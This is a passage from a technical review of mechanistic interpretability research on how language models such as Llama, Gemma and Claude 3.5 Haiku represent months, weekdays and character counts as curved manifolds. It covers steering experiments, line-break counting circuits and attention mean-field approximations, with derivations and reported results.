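However, the addition step cannot read month numbers directly from the circle. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, which depends on whether the starting month's number is odd or even. This alternation is a Fourier mode with six cycles per year, and it is uncorrelated with both coordinates of the annual circle. With the exponential kernel used earlier to illustrate the month circle ($\sigma = 0.5$), the alternating mode carries 2.6 percent of the variance, compared with 56 percent for the circle. Llama could read the month's number from high-frequency modes like this one, which carry little variance, or its MLPs could compute the number from the circle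 in a nonlinear step. The interventions on months in Llama 3 8B favour the nonlinear step, because they removed everything except the circle and the answer still changed. This inference assumes that Llama 3 8B adds in the same way as Llama 3.1 8B.

### Smooth steering near the output

Several of the same researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, found evidence for a much closer link between the circle and the model's behaviour. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) took vectors from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?". They averaged the vectors for questions with the same answer and drew a smooth closed curve, a periodic cubic spline, through the seven averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output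 probabilities for each answer. These averages also form a loop, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to the correct one.

Distances along the curve through the internal vectors correlate with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the internal vectors correlate less well, at 0.89 and 0.53. The team then moved the internal vector from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Tuesday to Friday, probability passed smoothly through Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between non-adjacent days and sometimes went to words that were not weekdays. For weekdays, a measure of how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal ones was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line.

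Part of this follows from the method. The curve passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday by construction, so the right order was almost guaranteed. The comparison also varied more than the path, since steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's vector, while steering along the line replaced the whole vector. The result of a reverse test is harder to attribute to the method. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and had an optimiser search for internal vectors that would produce it. For weekdays, the vectors it found followed the internal curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For months, the values were 0.75 and 0.32.

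These results show that the arrangement of the answers at layer 28 shapes the output, and that steering along straight lines works poorly. They are consistent with base-10 addition, since layer 28 comes after the addition and after the answer circle has formed. The team chose a late layer so that the geometry would be complete, and lists as a limitation that it steered only outputs, not intermediate quantities.

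Smooth output between two days is also weaker evidence of a continuous variable than it looks. Suppose the remaining layers simply turn the vector into scores by a weighted sum, and let $t$ run from 0 at Wednesday to 1 at Thursday along a nearly straight stretch of the curve. If each day leads the other by a margin $g$ at its own position, then

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{Thursday}}}{p_{\text{Wednesday}}} = (2t-1)\,g$$

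With $g = 3$ and only these two days considered, moving the vector in four equal steps raises Thursday's probability from 5 percent to 18, 50, 82 and 95 percent. The change is smooth even if no text leads the model to use a vector in between.

### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested whether the points between weekdays mean anything to the model. They built a periodic spline through seven weekday averages, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, but steered at layer 2, on the weekday token itself. Their main prompts were ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." If $a$ is the vector for a prompt about day $s$, $c_s$ is the average for that day and $\sigma(u)$ is the point at position $u$ on the spline, the steered vector is

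$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

At layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, as $u$ moved around the loop at a steady rate, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. At layer 28 the change was much smoother. The layer 2 steps also appeared on the arithmetic questions from the earlier study, so the choice of prompt does not explain the difference. On those questions, steering the weekday token gave the right answer about 70 percent of the time through layer 14 and never by layer 22, while steering the last token did not work until layer 18. This agrees well with the timing of the addition.

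The team also measured sensitivity, how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the residual stream at layer 28. Earlier work had found low sensitivity around vectors that a model normally produces. Around the weekday loop, sensitivity has seven minima, one at each day, which extend inwards and outwards like spokes. The effect depends heavily on the direction of the change. For small moves along the loop, Llama is 3.71 times as sensitive between days as at them, but averaged over all directions the ratio is only 1.12. The ratios are 6.68 and 1.30 in Mistral 7B, and 1.34 and 1.01 in GPT-2 XL. The steps along the loop are therefore clear in Llama and Mistral, but the average rise in sensitivity between days, which would suggest vectors the model doesn't normally produce, is slight in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL.

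Llama seems to make little use of the space between two weekdays to represent time of day. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reported that, in layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" moves Tuesday's vector towards Monday and "very late" moves it towards Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the weekday vector up to halfway to the next day changed the departure hour Llama predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size along a direction that separates late from early, but points away from the loop, changed it by an hour or more.

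Prompts that left the day uncertain did not produce vectors in the gaps between days either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday, her flight leaves", the vectors stayed near the spoke of one of the two days, and moved inwards by 21 to 27 percent when the prompt favoured neither. This pattern was clear for days two or three apart. The test is least informative for neighbouring days, where a continuous ring would be most plausible, because their clusters lay too close together to separate cleanly.

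In ordinary web text, vectors for the same weekday are widely scattered, and many appear to lie between days. To find out why, the team took 32,799 passages that ended in a weekday, swapped in each of the other six days, and subtracted the average of the seven resulting vectors from each one. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the loop's radius, leaving seven separate clusters. So most of the effect of context is a shift that all seven days share.

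Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekday circle is better understood as seven separate states than as a continuous ring. They acknowledge that the high sensitivity between days might be specific to the spline they used, that low sensitivity may not reliably identify normal vectors, and that scores for weekday words only partly explain the sevenfold pattern. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous concepts such as colour.

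### Positions, curves and computation

Predicting where seven points lie does not determine the curve between them. If $d$ is the number of days after Monday, the waves $\cos(2\pi d/7)$ and $\cos(2\pi\cdot 8d/7)$ have the same value on every day, but halfway between Monday and Tuesday one is 0.90 and the other is −0.90. The two waves cannot be told apart from the inner products between the seven vectors. A spline through the points is smooth by construction, and testing that curve requires data from between the days.

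Some words lie between the points. In layer 8 of Mistral, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found "winter" between December and January and "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday. Gupta and colleagues looked for intermediate points in texts that name particular weekdays, so their results do not rule out such words. The static theory can account for "winter", which has its own row of counts and is associated with a particular time of year. But "late on Monday" and "probably Tuesday" have no row of counts, and a theory based on word pairs does not predict whether they move a vector around the circle, inwards or off it altogether.

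The counts also don't explain how Llama does calendar arithmetic. They explain why the months have a wave with a period of twelve, but Llama adds with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which reflect how it represents decimal numbers. Small transformers trained only on modular addition compute with waves that fit the modulus, but Llama had learned ordinary addition and uses it for the calendar, even though it has a month circle.

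## Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a curved feature that belongs to no word

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, represents the number of characters since the last line break on a rippled curve much like the one for years. Unlike months, weekdays, years and states, this number has no name in the text, so it can't have a row in a table of word counts.

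### When to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, with a break after the last word that fits. To predict the break, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word. The input contains none of these directly, because it is a sequence of token numbers without lengths. One test prompt has lines of at most 50 characters and stops at character 42, after the words "also called". The word "tin" would fit on the line, but "aluminum", with its space and full stop, takes ten characters, so the line would have to break first.

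For a larger test, the team removed all line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability from the third line on, whatever the width.

### A curve through 150 counts

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 recovers the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but Haiku represents the count along a curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 vectors. Six principal components capture 95 percent of the variance among these vectors. The counts trace something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

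Nearby counts have similar vectors, counts further apart have negative cosine similarity, and counts further apart still have positive similarity again. The team calls this ringing and explains it by compression. Suppose that points on a circle should each resemble only their near neighbours, but that only five dimensions are available. The best five are the constant mode and the first two pairs of Fourier modes. If these have roughly equal eigenvalues, the similarity of two points separated by an angle $\theta$ is

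$$\tfrac{1}{5}\,(1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta)$$

This falls to −0.25 at about 104 degrees and rises back to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. The ripples are the higher Fourier modes of the static theory. On Haiku's real curve, sines and cosines capture at most 10 percent less variance than the same number of principal components, partly because the curve is uneven. Haiku's sparse features for the count respond to wider ranges at higher counts, so the resolution gets coarser towards the end of a long line.

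Open models have similar curves, but usually in later layers. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that a linear probe for the character count worked best at layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B ($R^2$ of 0.79) and layer 11 in Gemma 2 9B (0.87). The best layer was never one of the first two in any model tested. All the lines in this study had a width limit of 150 characters, so the space remaining was always 150 minus the count, and probing could not establish which of the two a model represented. Training data seems to matter more than size. GPT-2 XL predicted only 20 percent of line breaks correctly, while Pythia-410m, a model about a quarter as large, predicted 64 percent.

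### Counting with attention

Attention weights sum to one, so a head takes averages and cannot simply add up lengths. Gurnee and colleagues show how the last line break gets around this. Imagine a head that gives each of the $j$ tokens since the break a small fixed weight $\alpha$ and gives the rest, $1-\alpha j$, to the line-break token, which contributes nothing to the output. If a token of length $\ell_i$ contributes $\ell_i u$, where $u$ is a fixed vector, the head's output is

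$$\alpha\,(\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_j)\,u$$

This is proportional to the character count, but it works only for lines of up to $1/\alpha$ tokens, and it puts all the counts on one straight ray.

Haiku's heads estimate the count more crudely. One head in layer 0, the first layer, attends to the line break for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the break, it writes a vector representing roughly 5 to 20 characters. After that, it writes one for about 40 characters, the length of eight average tokens, and adjusts this down for short tokens and up for long ones. Its average output moves along an almost straight path. Other heads do the same at different distances from the break, and the sum of their outputs forms a curve. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers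 reach 0.97. The team left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention affects the count representation four times as much as the MLPs do.

The model gets each token's length from the input embedding. The average embeddings for tokens of each length, from 1 to 14 characters, lie roughly on a circle with a ripple. Unlike the character count, length is a property of the token itself, so the static theory might explain this circle. For example, long words are more likely than short ones to follow a line break, because they are less likely to fit on the previous line. The theory would then explain the token lengths that go into the count, but not how the model adds them up over a line.

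### Twisting one curve onto another

The line-break token represents the width of the line it ended as a position on a second curve. A few attention heads, which the team calls boundary heads, compare this width with the current count. In the residual stream the two curves are poorly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the linear maps that a boundary head uses to compute its attention scores, the similarity reaches nearly 1, and each count aligns with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the line width.

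Fourier modes make this easy. Rotating the $n$th pair of coordinates by $n\delta$ moves every point the same distance along the curve. If $\theta_i$ is the angle for count $i$, $\theta_k$ the angle for width $k$ and $a_n$ the amplitude of the $n$th mode, the attention score becomes

$$\sum_n a_n^2 \cos\big(n(\theta_k - \theta_i - \delta)\big)$$

The score depends only on the gap between width and count, and it is highest when the gap equals $\delta$. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the score would instead be their product, which grows with both. Gurnee and colleagues point out that for most highly curved loops, no linear map slides the loop along itself in this way. Waves are therefore useful to Haiku because later layers can shift them, and this advantage does not depend on any similarity in the text.

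Each boundary head has its own offset, so the sum of several heads separates cases that a single head would barely distinguish, such as 5 characters left and 17. The space remaining lies on a flatter curve, with two principal components capturing 92 percent of the variance. At about 90 percent of the network's depth, the space remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that do not. On real text, this boundary ranks a place with a line break above one without a break 91 percent of the time.

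### Changing the count

Removing the six-dimensional subspace from one early layer noticeably worsened Haiku's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The team also edited the count in the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average for another count, at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Replacing the estimate of the space remaining also changed the prediction.

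A third test changed the text to disrupt attention. In files that record changes to code, the string "@@" marks a place where counting should restart, and some of the counting heads attend to it. When the team inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and Haiku no longer predicted the break properly. Of 180 two-character strings tested, most lowered the probability of a break only moderately, and those that lowered it sharply were mostly from code. The count at a token thus depends on a learned rule about which tokens to attend to, and a table of word pairs does not contain that rule.

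### Why averaging over a word removes the count

A row of $M^\star$ pools all the occurrences of a word, and a type centroid averages its vectors over them. The word "the" occurs at nearly every position in a line. Suppose the vector for one occurrence of word $w$ at count $c$ is a sum of a part for the word, a part $\varphi(c)$ for the count and other parts unrelated to either. The centroid of $w$ is then, up to a constant,

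$$t_w + \sum_c P(c \mid w)\,\varphi(c)$$

where $t_w$ is the part for the word. If most words are spread over the line in about the same way, the sum is nearly the same vector for all of them, and it disappears when one subtracts the overall average. Slight preferences would survive, such as that of long words for the start of a line, but the curve of 150 counts would not.

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by averaging instead over all words at the same character count, which required knowing in advance to group by count. They report that probing did poorly at first because they did not yet know to separate the count from the line width, and that sparse features found without labels helped them identify the right variables.

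### A theory for any feature with a distance

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as hues on a colour wheel or dates in a year. The theory does not refer to words or co-occurrence, so it covers character counts as well as months.

The theory makes two assumptions. The first is that each value $z$ has its own direction $\phi(z)$ in the representation, a vector of length one, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. It follows that a feature shaped like a circle gives a closed loop and one shaped like an interval gives an open curve, though either may bend through many dimensions. The second assumption is that, for values close together, cosine similarity is a smooth decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$. For two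 such vectors,

$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(z')\|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

A small step in the feature therefore produces a proportional step in the representation. Adding up these steps gives the main theorem, which states that the length of any path along the curve equals the length of the corresponding path in the feature times $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$. This holds even when straight-line distances are badly distorted, as they are by ringing.

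Modell and colleagues tested this on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model and on the years 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. For dates, distance along the curve correlated with distance in the calendar at 0.97. The match was weaker for colours. The years were in nearly perfect order but unevenly spaced along the curve. The team then replaced the year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the distance from 1990 to 1999 is almost five times the distance from 1900 to 1909. The logarithmic scale is plausible, but the team adopted it after the plain scale had failed, and many curves can be made to fit if the distance can be chosen freely.

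Haiku's uneven count curve would also need a stretched scale. On that scale, a kernel could still depend only on the difference between two counts, but the counts would not be evenly spaced, and the eigenvectors would only approximate waves, as with the US states.

The smoothness assumption also conflicts with the exponential kernel that fits word counts. If similarity falls as $e^{-d/\sigma}$, the squared length of a small step is about $2d/\sigma$, whereas on a smooth curve it would be proportional to $d^2$. Each halving of the step size then multiplies the total path length by $\sqrt{2}$, so the length grows without limit. Keeping only a finite number of waves makes the curve smooth again, so the two theories are compatible only after this compression.

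*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) connects a curve's shape with its use: the more dimensions the curve bends through, the more functions of the feature a later layer can read with a weighted sum. In layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, such sums can separate the decades on the curve for the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books, and moving the model's representation along the curve changes the years the model gives. Like the 2025 theory, this method starts from a trained model's vectors. Neither derives the similarity between two values from text, whereas $M^\star$ does this for words.

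### What could take the place of the co-occurrence matrix

If the similarity of two contexts depended only on the difference between their counts, the wave argument would apply again. Gurnee and colleagues work this out for a circle, using an assumed similarity. A line of text has two ends, so the open-scale version fits better. For exponential kernels that fade over a tenth to a half of the line, the formulas Karkada and colleagues derived for calendar years imply that the first two components turn through roughly 250 to 280 degrees from the start of the line to the end. The average turns that T-Tech measured add up to 289 degrees in Llama 3.1 8B, 283 in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and 262 in Gemma 2 9B. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since many smooth open curves would look similar.

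Getting such a kernel from data is harder. One option is to treat contexts as similar if their next-token distributions are similar, which *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) formalises as a predictive similarity kernel. This may work near the output. In layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, Wurgaft and colleagues found that distances along the internal curves for letters and ages correlate at 0.999 with distances between output distributions. But this kernel fails for counts in the middle of a line. With lines of 150 characters, a break is about equally unlikely after 20 characters and after 60, so the count hardly affects the next token, yet Haiku represents the two counts with different vectors.

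Looking further ahead in the text gives a better explanation. Suppose a line of width $k$ ends with $s$ unused characters because the next word did not fit. From count $c$, the break comes after $k-c-s$ more characters. Well before the end of the line, the distribution of $s$ should hardly depend on $c$, so changing the count only shifts the distribution of the number of characters left before the break. The overlap between the distributions for two counts then depends only on the difference $\Delta c$ between the counts. If $s$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5, the overlap is $1-|\Delta c|/6$ for counts less than six characters apart and zero otherwise. This is the narrow kernel that Gurnee and colleagues assumed, and it would produce ringing when represented in few dimensions. The explanation remains a conjecture, because this argument does not show that training makes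 a network's inner products match the overlap.

The conjecture also has a problem with lines of different widths. A context 40 characters into an 80-character line and one 80 characters into a 120-character line have the same time to the next break, so this kernel would put them together. Haiku does so only after its boundary heads have computed the space remaining, about a third of the way through the network. In the first layers, it represents the count and the width separately because it needs both to compute the difference. A kernel based on what comes next could at best predict that difference, but a theory of the early layers would also have to predict the count and the width.

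## Average attention as an operator that carries word geometry through the layers

Averaging over all occurrences of a word removes the curve of character counts and leaves the type centroid, the nearest thing in a deep layer to a static embedding. To predict how these centroids move from layer to layer, Adler and colleagues replace each attention head with a fixed table of how much one token type attends to another on average. They compute the centroids at every layer from these tables, the input embeddings and the model's weights, without running the model on any text.

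### Attention between token types

Take one attention head and one occurrence of a token of type $s$. Let $A_{st}$ be the total attention the head pays from there to all tokens of type $t$ in the text so far, and let $\bar v_t$ be the attention-weighted average of what it reads at those tokens. The head's output is the sum of $A_{st}\bar v_t$ over all types. If $E_s$ stands for the average over every occurrence of $s$ in a corpus, the head's average output is

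$$\bar z_s = \sum_t \Big(E_s[A_{st}]\,E_s[\bar v_t] + \mathrm{Cov}_s(A_{st}, \bar v_t)\Big)$$

So far this is exact. The attention mean field, or kernel, is the table with entries $P_{st} = E_s[A_{st}]$. Each of its rows sums to one, so it is itself a possible attention pattern. Two assumptions then give a much simpler update:

$$\hat z_s = \sum_t P_{st}\,v(c_t)$$

One assumption is that the covariance is zero, so how much a head attends to a type is uncorrelated with the value it gets there. The other is that the average value from type $t$ equals the value at the centroid $c_t$. This can fail because the value map $v$ includes the layer norm here and so is not quite linear, and because tokens of type $t$ near $s$ may differ from those elsewhere.

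For example, suppose there are only two types, "July" and "beach", with centroids $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and $v$ halves a vector. From "July", the head puts 0.7 of its attention on "July" and 0.3 on "beach". From "beach", it puts 0.4 on "July" and 0.6 on "beach". It then adds $(0.7, 0.3)$ to the vector for "July" and $(0.4, 0.6)$ to the vector for "beach", which become $(2.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.4, 2.6)$. The difference between them grows from $(2,-2)$ to $(2.3,-2.3)$ because the head puts more attention on "July" from "July" (0.7) than from "beach" (0.4). If the two rows of the table were equal, the head would add the same vector to both types, and the distance between them would not change.

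The same example shows how the covariance assumption can fail. Suppose the head puts 0.5 of its attention on "beach" for half the occurrences of "July", where the second coordinate of the value is 1.4, and 0.1 for the other half, where it is 0.6. The average attention is still 0.3 and the average value is still 1, so the kernel predicts 0.30. The true average is 0.38, because the head attends more to "beach" when the value is larger.

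### Running the network on averages

To get from one layer to the next, the method adds up the contributions of all heads $h$ and then applies the layer's MLP, with its layer norm (LN), once per type:

$$m_s = c_s + \sum_h \hat z_s^{\,h}, \qquad c_s^{\text{next}} = m_s + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(m_s))$$

The result becomes the input to the next layer. Adler and colleagues call this procedure an open-loop rollout because the results are never corrected against the model's real activations. Any error in an early layer carries through to the later ones.

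They tested it on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. They estimated the kernels from a few million tokens of OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, cut into inputs of 512 tokens. The tables cover the 1,000 most frequent token types, which make up 64 to 68 percent of the text. Two more columns hold the attention to the first token of the input and to all remaining types. In GPT-2 and Gemma, the first token receives about 40 percent of all attention, a common pattern known as an attention sink, and the 1,000 tracked types receive about 42 percent.

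The main score is the centred cosine. It is the cosine between each type's predicted and true centroids after subtracting the overall average from both, averaged over types and layers. For GPT-2 and Gemma, the kernel came from one half of the documents and the true centroids from the other half.

The team also replaced the kernel with simpler tables to see which of its features matter:

| Source of the attention table | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 14B |
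|---|---|---|---|
| Measured kernel | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Co-occurrence within five words | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
| No context: each type on its own | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
| The same average row for every type | 0.786 | 0.682 | 0.430 |
| Attention spread evenly over types | 0.776 | 0.666 | 0.061 |
| Rows shuffled between types | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.245 |
| First layer's kernel at every layer | 0.561 | 0.712 | 0.591 |
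| Kernel averaged over layers | 0.732 | 0.702 | 0.114 |

The measured kernel does best in all three models. In GPT-2 and Gemma, giving every type the same row is about as good as ignoring context, as the two-type example suggests. Shuffling the rows is worse, because each type then receives another type's context. The table's bottom two rows show that average attention changes with depth. In GPT-2, using the first layer's kernel at every layer is much worse than using no context.

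The scores look less impressive as angles or distances. A cosine of 0.830 corresponds to an angle of 34 degrees. In Gemma, the average gap between a predicted and a true centroid is 59 percent of the average distance from a true centroid to the centre of the cloud. The figure is 43 percent for GPT-2 and 64 percent for Qwen. The prediction gets the broad arrangement of frequent tokens right but could easily miss finer differences between similar words.

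### How much of the kernel is co-occurrence

The kernel already contains a table of word counts. Let $\bar n_{st}$ be the average number of tokens of type $t$ available to a head at an occurrence of $s$. Then

$$P_{st} = W_{st}\,\bar n_{st}$$

where $W_{st}$ is the average attention per available token of type $t$. The counts $\bar n_{st}$ come from the corpus and need no model. If a head paid the same attention to every token, $W_{st}$ would be the same for all types and the kernel would follow the counts. In trained models of the Pythia family, $W$ varies across types by a factor of more than 20 in some heads and hardly at all in others. How closely the kernel resembles co-occurrence therefore depends heavily on the head.

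The kernels of some heads could be computed from the text alone. For a head that always attends to the previous token, $P_{st}$ is the share of occurrences of $s$ that come directly after $t$. A duplicate-token head, which attends to copies of the current token, has a kernel concentrated on the diagonal. In GPT-2, Adler and colleagues found both kinds among the heads whose average output the mean field predicts best. Four of the six most predictable heads were also among the eight whose removal from the rollout did the most damage.

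The team counted how often two types appear within five words of each other and used the table of counts in place of attention at every layer. They conclude that co-occurrence reproduces much of the effect of average attention. But the resulting scores of 0.834 and 0.724 look close to the real ones mainly because the run without any context already comes close. Co-occurrence accounts for about a third of the measured kernel's improvement over that context-free run in GPT-2, and about a quarter in Gemma.

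This may understate what corpus counts could do. The table leaves out words more than five away and counts words on both sides, whereas a head cannot attend to later words. But the test is not purely statistical, because it takes from the trained model each head's total share of attention to the tracked types, as well as the value maps and MLPs.

Qwen's score of 0.258 is a poor measure of how useful co-occurrence is in that model, because a few coordinates of its vectors are far larger than the rest. The layer norm rescales the vector using all coordinates, so a small relative error in a large coordinate affects every other one. When Adler and colleagues fixed the large coordinates at their corpus values, co-occurrence scored 0.498 and the measured kernel 0.826. Most of the remaining gap came from the first layer, since using the measured kernel there and co-occurrence in the other 39 layers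 gave a score of 0.761.

The kernel also depends on the text used to estimate it. In predicting centroids on OpenWebText, a GPT-2 kernel estimated from books published before 1919 scored 0.826, compared with 0.910 for a kernel from OpenWebText itself and 0.799 without context. A kernel from FineWeb, another collection of web pages, scored 0.900. GPT-2's weights are the same in all these runs, so a good part of the kernel's contribution reflects the text.

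### What average attention does to a circle

If attention followed co-occurrence exactly, each layer would apply something close to the static theory's matrix again. Write $r_{st} = P(s,t)/(P(s)P(t))$ for how far a pair co-occurs above chance, with $P(\cdot)$ now denoting frequencies in the corpus. A row of the normalised co-occurrence table then has the entries $P(t)\,r_{st}$, and the head's output splits into two sums:

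$$\sum_t P(t)\,v(c_t) \;+\; \sum_t P(t)\,(r_{st}-1)\,v(c_t)$$

The left-hand sum is the same for every $s$, so subtracting the average removes it. In the right-hand sum, $r_{st}-1$ is close to the entry of $M^\star$ that Karkada and colleagues use when the pair co-occurs at near the chance rate. For pairs that co-occur well above chance, $r_{st}-1$ is larger than that entry. At ten times chance, for example, $r_{st}-1$ is 9, while the entry of $M^\star$ is 1.64.

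This suggests that average attention should keep the months in order on their circle but change the relative size of the circle and its ripples. Suppose the attention $p(a)$ from a word at date $\theta$ in the year to a word at date $\theta + a$ depends only on the gap $a$, and treat $v$ as linear. If the words' vectors contain a wave with $n$ cycles per year, then by the same argument as for word embeddings, attention leaves its wavelength unchanged and multiplies it by $\sum_a p(a)\,e^{ina}$, which depends on $n$.

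When attention fades with distance, the factor is largest for the slow annual wave. With the exponential kernel used earlier for word counts ($\sigma = 0.5$), the circle has 2.9 times the variance of the first ripple in the embeddings. A head whose attention follows the same kernel multiplies the circle's amplitude by 2.9 relative to the ripple's, so the variance ratio in its output is about 25. Average attention of this kind smooths the shape. MLP neurons can do the reverse by creating faster waves from the annual one.

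Attention only covers the current and earlier tokens, so $p(a)$ need not equal $p(-a)$, and the factor can be complex. A complex factor rotates the wave as well as scaling it. A head that always attended from a month to the month before would write a circle rotated by 30 degrees and a first ripple rotated by 60, and the months would still be in order. However, the calculation assumes that the whole kernel depends only on the offset between months. Symmetric word counts don't guarantee this, because $P$ also contains the rate $W$, and a head might attend to "May" differently from "June" for reasons unrelated to the season.

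### The cost of applying the MLP to an average

To find the source of the errors, Adler and colleagues started each layer from the true centroids and added the approximations one at a time. When they used the exact average output of attention and approximated only the MLP, by applying it at the average, the cosine between the predicted and true centroids at the next layer was about 0.02 to 0.03 below 1. Reading values at the centroid and dropping the covariance each lowered the cosine by at most about 0.005 more per layer. Most of the rollout's error therefore comes from the MLPs and accumulates over the layers.

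This step is the weak one because a neuron's average output can differ from its output at the average input. Suppose a neuron passes positive inputs on and outputs zero for negative ones, and a word's occurrences give it the inputs 1 and −1 equally often. Its average output is 0.5, but its output at the average input is 0. If the inputs were 3 and 1, both would be 2. The error appears only when the inputs from a word's occurrences fall on both sides of a bend in the neuron's function.

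Some evidence suggests that this happens often. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that, in GPT-2 Medium, context predicts where an MLP needs its nonlinearity, and adding the token's identity does not improve the prediction. A linear map can therefore be enough for some occurrences of a word but not for others.

Each layer adds little error to the predicted centroid, but the predictions of what each layer writes are less accurate. The MLP output computed at the average has a mean centred cosine of 0.77 with the true average output in GPT-2 and 0.86 in Gemma. The cosine is lowest in the middle of the network, at 0.65 in two of GPT-2's layers. The predicted output of the attention blocks is no better, with averages between 0.78 and 0.87 across the five models. These errors have a limited effect on a single step because the centroid also includes everything that earlier layers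 wrote.

The MLP step is much harder to predict in the two Llama models than in the others. Their attention is just as predictable, but many of their centroids lie where the MLP curves sharply. The rollout averaged 0.719 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.499 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Nearly all of the smaller model's failure happens in one early layer's MLP, which multiplies the incoming error by 17. Each later layer increases the error by only about 5 percent. When Adler and colleagues shrank the incoming error, the same MLP multiplied it by only about 1.6, so the cause is the function's curvature rather than a steep slope. About 25 of this MLP's 8,192 hidden units account for 95 percent of the nonlinear part of the growth. The worst errors were on punctuation, line breaks and function words, but leaving out punctuation and whitespace did not fix the rollout. They could not say why this model has units so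 close to a bend.

### What the average leaves out

A contextual representation is the sum of its type centroid and a remainder that depends on the text. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gave an early measure of the balance between them, the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different contexts, which falls with depth. Adler and colleagues measured the share of variance explained by token type, weighting every coordinate equally. This share drops from 90 percent at the input to about 25 percent by the last block in GPT-2, and from 85 percent near the input to about 15 percent in the deep layers in Gemma. So even a perfect rollout would predict only a small part of the variance in those layers.

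The remainder matters for prediction. To measure this, the team built a version of the kernel for a particular text $X$. It keeps only the types that occur in the text and rescales their rates so that they sum to one. If each type occurs at most once, the predicted attention is

$$\hat A_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}$$

and the head reads each type's corpus-average value. The prediction takes account of which words are present but not of their order. When the team substituted it for the real attention in ordinary web text, the next-token loss rose by 2.36 in both GPT-2 and Gemma. The probability of the correct token therefore fell by a factor of about 11. Shuffling the preceding words while keeping the real attention raised the loss by a similar amount, 2.53 in GPT-2 and 2.72 in Gemma.

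In Gemma, not all of this increase in loss comes from missing information about the context. On random tokens, where order carries no information, the same substitution still raised Gemma's loss by 2.00, while it lowered GPT-2's slightly.

*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) had found much smaller effects. It replaced the attention weights of several pretrained transformers with constant averages over many inputs, and performance on six tasks fell by only 8 percent on average, though better models lost more. Those tasks evidently depend less on the exact context than next-token prediction does.

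The difference between a head's real output and its prediction for a text has two parts:

$$z - \hat z = \sum_t (A_{st}-\hat A_{st})\,\bar v_t + \sum_t \hat A_{st}\,(\bar v_t - \mu_t)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the corpus-average value for type $t$. The left-hand sum is large when a head attends to unexpected words, as induction heads do. The right-hand sum is large when the attended words carry information specific to the text. In ordinary web text, unexpected attention makes up about 60 percent of the deviation in both GPT-2 and Gemma. But GPT-2 deviates just as much on random tokens, so the size of the deviation alone is weak evidence of whether a model uses context.

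The deviation can also carry information about a task. Adler and colleagues gave Gemma prompts with five worked examples of a task, such as "hot: cold", and averaged each head's output at the final colon. They subtracted the mean-field prediction for a colon and chose the ten heads with the largest differences. Adding those differences to a prompt without examples, such as "good:", produced the right antonym 76 percent of the time. The same method worked 93 percent of the time for past tenses but almost never for capitals or currencies. Adding the same heads' outputs without the subtraction worked slightly better for antonyms and past tenses, so the experiment does not show that only the deviation carries task information.

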